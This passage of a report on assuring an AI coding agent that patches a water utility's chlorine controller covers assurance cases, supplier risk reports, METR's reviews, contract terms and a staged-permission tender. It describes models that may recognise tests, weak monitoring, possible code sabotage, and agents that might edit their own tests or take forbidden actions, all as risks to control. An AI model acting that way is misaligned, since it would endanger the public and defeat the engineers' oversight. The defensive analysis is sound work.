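|---|---|---|
| The compiler | Tests of the executable, the checksum | The hazard study, the approved requirement |
| The agent's model | Trial results, reviews by the agent | The proof and the human-written tests for the program already installed |
| Night flow in the water main | The hazard study | The proof, the tests, the checksum |
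| The controller hardware | Tests on the spare unit, timing analysis | The approved requirement |

If nobody knows what a change affects, Koch would widen the recheck. Some of these changes happen without anyone touching the program. Krentsel and colleagues describe software for a graphics processor that worked until a driver update left it with too little memory. Somebody at the utility therefore has to own each assumption. If the operations team reduces night flow to save energy, the owner of the flow assumption needs to know.

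### Cases written to justify a decision already made

The people who write an assurance case usually want the project to go ahead, so they may look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case (an assurance case about safety). Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

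AI agents make this easier, since they can write a fluent case for almost any conclusion in minutes. The usual response is to have someone independent look for flaws in the argument. OpenAI has adopted a version of this for its own training runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the procedure. After the training team writes a safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond to the report. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause the affected runs.

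A utility could adopt the dissent report at little cost. An engineer from a neighbouring utility might spend a day on the chlorine case and write two pages on how the patch could hurt someone. The utility would answer each point in writing and pay the engineer the same whatever the outcome. An agent can write a dissent report too, but Krentsel and colleagues point out that extra reviewing agents cannot remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete documents. The engineer can look beyond those documents, for example by asking the night shift about the flow.

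Independent challenge fails if the challenger does not examine the evidence. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had not read the reports it was supposed to check. A utility should therefore expect a dissent report to contain specific objections, and treat a report without any as a sign that the reviewer had too little time or access.

### Reading a supplier's own case

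AI suppliers have begun writing such arguments about their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues from eight claims that there is little risk of serious harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. It lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes a review of the assessment, written by the company's own model, Claude. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is about the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter.

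Outside reviewers have found such conclusions more convincing than the arguments for them. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and agreed with the claim only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

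In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the August claims about misalignment (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They also agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

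For a buyer, the reason a model is judged safe can matter more than the judgment itself, because it affects whether the next model is likely to be safe too. Good safeguards may also keep the next model safe, but if the current model is safe because it is not capable enough to do great harm, an upgrade could remove that protection.

These reviews also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access in November, when it judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was low but that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*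 (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose this redaction, so readers at least know that they cannot check the main grounds for its conclusions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR itself discloses such ties. Its published criticisms suggest that it does not simply favour Anthropic, but they do not answer the objection about authority, because a reviewer who depends on the supplier's permission can lose access at any time.

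OpenAI is at an earlier stage. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use or release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside groups, including METR, assess its models and safeguards from within the company. The pilot's rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, and a utility could use the same headings in its audit clause.

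None of these documents assesses how well a model patches a pump controller. A utility could use them to support a narrow claim, such as that the model is unlikely to sabotage its users' code, and list the reviewers' doubts beside that claim.

### A minimum evidence package

Public buyers often receive hundreds of pages from a supplier without learning what they need to know. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, by the AI evaluation research group TAIRC, proposes that the written record is complete when a qualified reviewer can reconstruct the buyer's decision from it without relying on the sales presentation.

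Before evaluating any product, the agency itself writes the first part, which covers the task, the people it affects, the prohibited uses, and the decisions that stay with officials. The rest identifies the exact system, including any reseller or integrator that can alter its output. It also covers tests on realistic work, who may act on the results, the buyer's rights under the contract, and which changes require a new test.

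The package is a good outline for a utility because it makes the buyer define the job first and ties test results to one configuration. TAIRC also sensibly holds that trade secrets should affect how a supplier discloses information, perhaps in a confidential annex or a controlled test room, but should not end the inquiry.

The package is too general for a coding agent. TAIRC's main example is a tool that summarises documents, and the article does not discuss hazard studies, access to live equipment, liability or agents that change code. It sets no pass marks and gives no example of an agency that has used the whole package. A utility would have to add the assurance case to the package.

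### What the contract has to secure

Each weakness in the evidence suggests a contract term. For example, if a trial's results apply to only one version of the agent, the utility needs the right to keep that version.

| Term | What the contract should require |
|---|---|
| Frozen version | The supplier keeps one dated version of the model, instructions and filters available for 12 months, and gives 90 days' notice of any change |
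| Retesting | The utility may repeat its trial on any version, using tasks the supplier has not seen, and may share the results with other utilities |
| Logs | The utility stores a record of everything the agent read, ran and wrote, for as long as the resulting program is in service |
| Auditors | The utility chooses the auditor. The supplier may protect trade secrets but cannot veto findings, and the auditor may say what the supplier withheld |
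| Separation | No agent or account that writes a change may approve it, edit its tests or control its reviewer |
| Rollback | The supplier restores the previous version of the agent within a day. The utility keeps the old controller program where the agent cannot reach it |
| Incident notice | The supplier reports serious failures within 24 hours, including those at other customers, and states how many jobs the agent has done |
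| Exit | The utility leaves with its code, tests and logs in a usable format, and the supplier deletes its copies |

Some of these terms need exceptions. If somebody finds a security hole in the frozen version, the supplier may have to change it overnight. The contract can allow that, but the agent should lose its permission to merge or install until the utility has tested the new version.

Liability is harder to settle. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the utility pays \$60,000 a year and a chlorine overdose costs it \$3 million, that limit covers 2% of the loss. Few suppliers would accept unlimited liability for a plant they do not run, and it would be unfair to blame the supplier if the hazard study was wrong.

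A reasonable compromise is to divide liability by cause. The supplier would have a much higher liability limit, backed by insurance, for harm caused by an unannounced version change, an action outside the agent's permissions or a missing log. The utility would remain liable for its requirements, hazard study and approvals. A mistake in the agent's patch that both the tests and the reviewer missed is not clearly either side's fault, so the contract should state each side's share of the liability. Without good logs, neither side could show what caused the harm. The utility would still have to answer to its customers and regulator, however the contract divides liability.

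### A tender for the dosing pump

The following tender combines requirements from aviation, industrial security and recent studies of coding agents. No utility has issued it, and its numbers are judgments that engineers should adjust for their own plant.

1. **The work.** Replace the chlorine controller's communications library with the corrected version, and raise the sensor timeout from 10 seconds to 30. Change nothing else in the trip rule.
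2. **Decisions that stay with the utility.** The utility's engineers have approved the 30-second limit in a signed hazard study. They also write the acceptance tests. The agent may question these decisions but may not change them.
3. **The system on offer.** Bidders name the exact model, instructions, tools, permissions and memory settings, and every company whose computers will handle the code.
4. **Starting point.** The agent begins at "advise" and moves up one degree at a time, after the supplier and the utility have produced all the evidence for that degree and the ones below it.
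5. **Loss of permission.** The agent returns to "advise" if it attempts a forbidden action, and stays there until the utility has investigated. If any part of the system on offer changes, it may do no more than advise until it has passed a new trial.
6. **Price.** Bidders quote separately for each degree and for supporting a repeat of the trial. The utility may stop at any degree without penalty.

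| Degree | What the agent may do | Evidence the utility needs first | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Read a copy of the code and write an impact analysis | An isolated machine that staff have tried to break out of, and sound analyses of ten past changes, including one that affected a trip | Engineers decide what to change and write the patch |
| Propose | Write a patch in a working copy | An acceptance trial on the utility's own code, with hostile inputs, in which reviewers accept the agent's patches nearly as often as their colleagues' | An engineer reviews every line, and testers run the tests |
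| Merge | Add a patch to the master copy of the program once it passes every automatic check | A proof that only approved behaviour changed, a gate the agent cannot alter, and 300 consecutive patches of the same kind in which an independent check found no fault | An engineer approves the finished program before anyone installs it |
| Install | Load the approved program into the live controller | 4,602 simulated emergencies on a spare controller without a failure, a separate high-chlorine cut-off, and a timed rehearsal of restoring the old program | Two people approve the exact program, and an operator on site can stop the agent |

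The 300 patches would show with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the agent's patches are faulty. This evidence is far too weak for unsupervised installation, but at this degree an engineer still approves the program. All 300 patches must come from one version of the agent. At 20 patches a month, that would take 15 months, which is longer than the version stays frozen, so a single utility would have to negotiate a longer freeze or pool its results with others.

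The three-day test for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 puts the controller through 4,602 simulated emergencies. The results are evidence about the controller, not the agent, so the utility has to repeat the test for every program. The test covers only the kinds of emergency that the rig can simulate. Since the patch was urgent enough to justify using an agent, engineers would also need to protect the sensor's network while the test runs.

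Under this tender, a new supplier's agent would be limited to "advise" or "propose" on its first job, so the utility should not expect it to install the chlorine patch itself.

### Who pays, and whether a small utility could manage

There seem to be no published costs for this kind of evidence, but a rough estimate is \$70,000, assuming an engineer's time costs \$100 an hour. Preparing an acceptance trial with about 105 tasks might take 315 hours, at three hours per task. Engineers might spend another 120 hours doing some of the tasks themselves for comparison, and 115 hours reviewing patches and logs. The estimate also includes \$15,000 for a test rig.

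| Degree | Extra cost for one utility | Extra cost each if 20 utilities share |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | \$4,000 | \$4,000 |
| Propose | \$70,000 | \$7,500 |
| Merge | \$30,000 | \$7,500 |
| Install | \$50,000 | \$50,000 |

The shared figures include 40 to 60 hours of local work, because each utility has to check that the common tests suit its own equipment. Sharing doesn't reduce installation costs, which are mostly for a separate cut-off with its own sensor and wiring. A plant that already has such a cut-off would pay much less.

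Repeating the review for a new version of the agent would cost about \$11,500. A utility whose supplier replaced the model every eight weeks would spend about \$75,000 a year on these reviews, so the freeze is probably the most valuable term in the contract.

Suppose a small utility makes four patches a year and the agent saves 30 hours on each, worth \$12,000 a year. If the utility paid for its own trial and one repeat a year, it would save only \$500 a year after paying for the repeat, and would never recover the \$70,000 spent on the original trial. If it shared the trial, it could roughly break even in the first year, before paying the supplier's fees. These sums leave out the benefit of closing security holes sooner, which could be larger than the labour savings but is much harder to estimate.

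Suppliers would at first pay to keep old versions, store records and report incidents, then include those costs in their prices. The utility would pay for the hazard study, the tests and the reviewers, and its customers would eventually pay through their bills. Even without these costs, fewer than half of American water utilities can comfortably cover their running costs. The free or assisted access that AI companies are offering would reduce the cost of the model but not the cost of checking its work.

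Staffing is an obstacle as well as money. Most of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve fewer than 3,300 people, and many have no software engineer. A town without one could use an agent for advice, with help from a consultant, but it has nobody to review a proposed patch. TAIRC suggests that smaller agencies collaborate on evaluation, narrow the use or require the supplier to support testing. For a town waterworks, the most practical arrangement would be a regional team, perhaps run by a state association, that tests one agent on a common type of controller and reviews the patches for every member. The town's operator would still have to supply local facts, such as how fast the water moves at night.

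The controller's manufacturer could provide the same service, but it would be judging patches to its own product. Sharing a trial also means that an attack the common tests miss could succeed at all 20 plants. Each utility should therefore keep a few tests of its own that neither the supplier nor the other members have seen.
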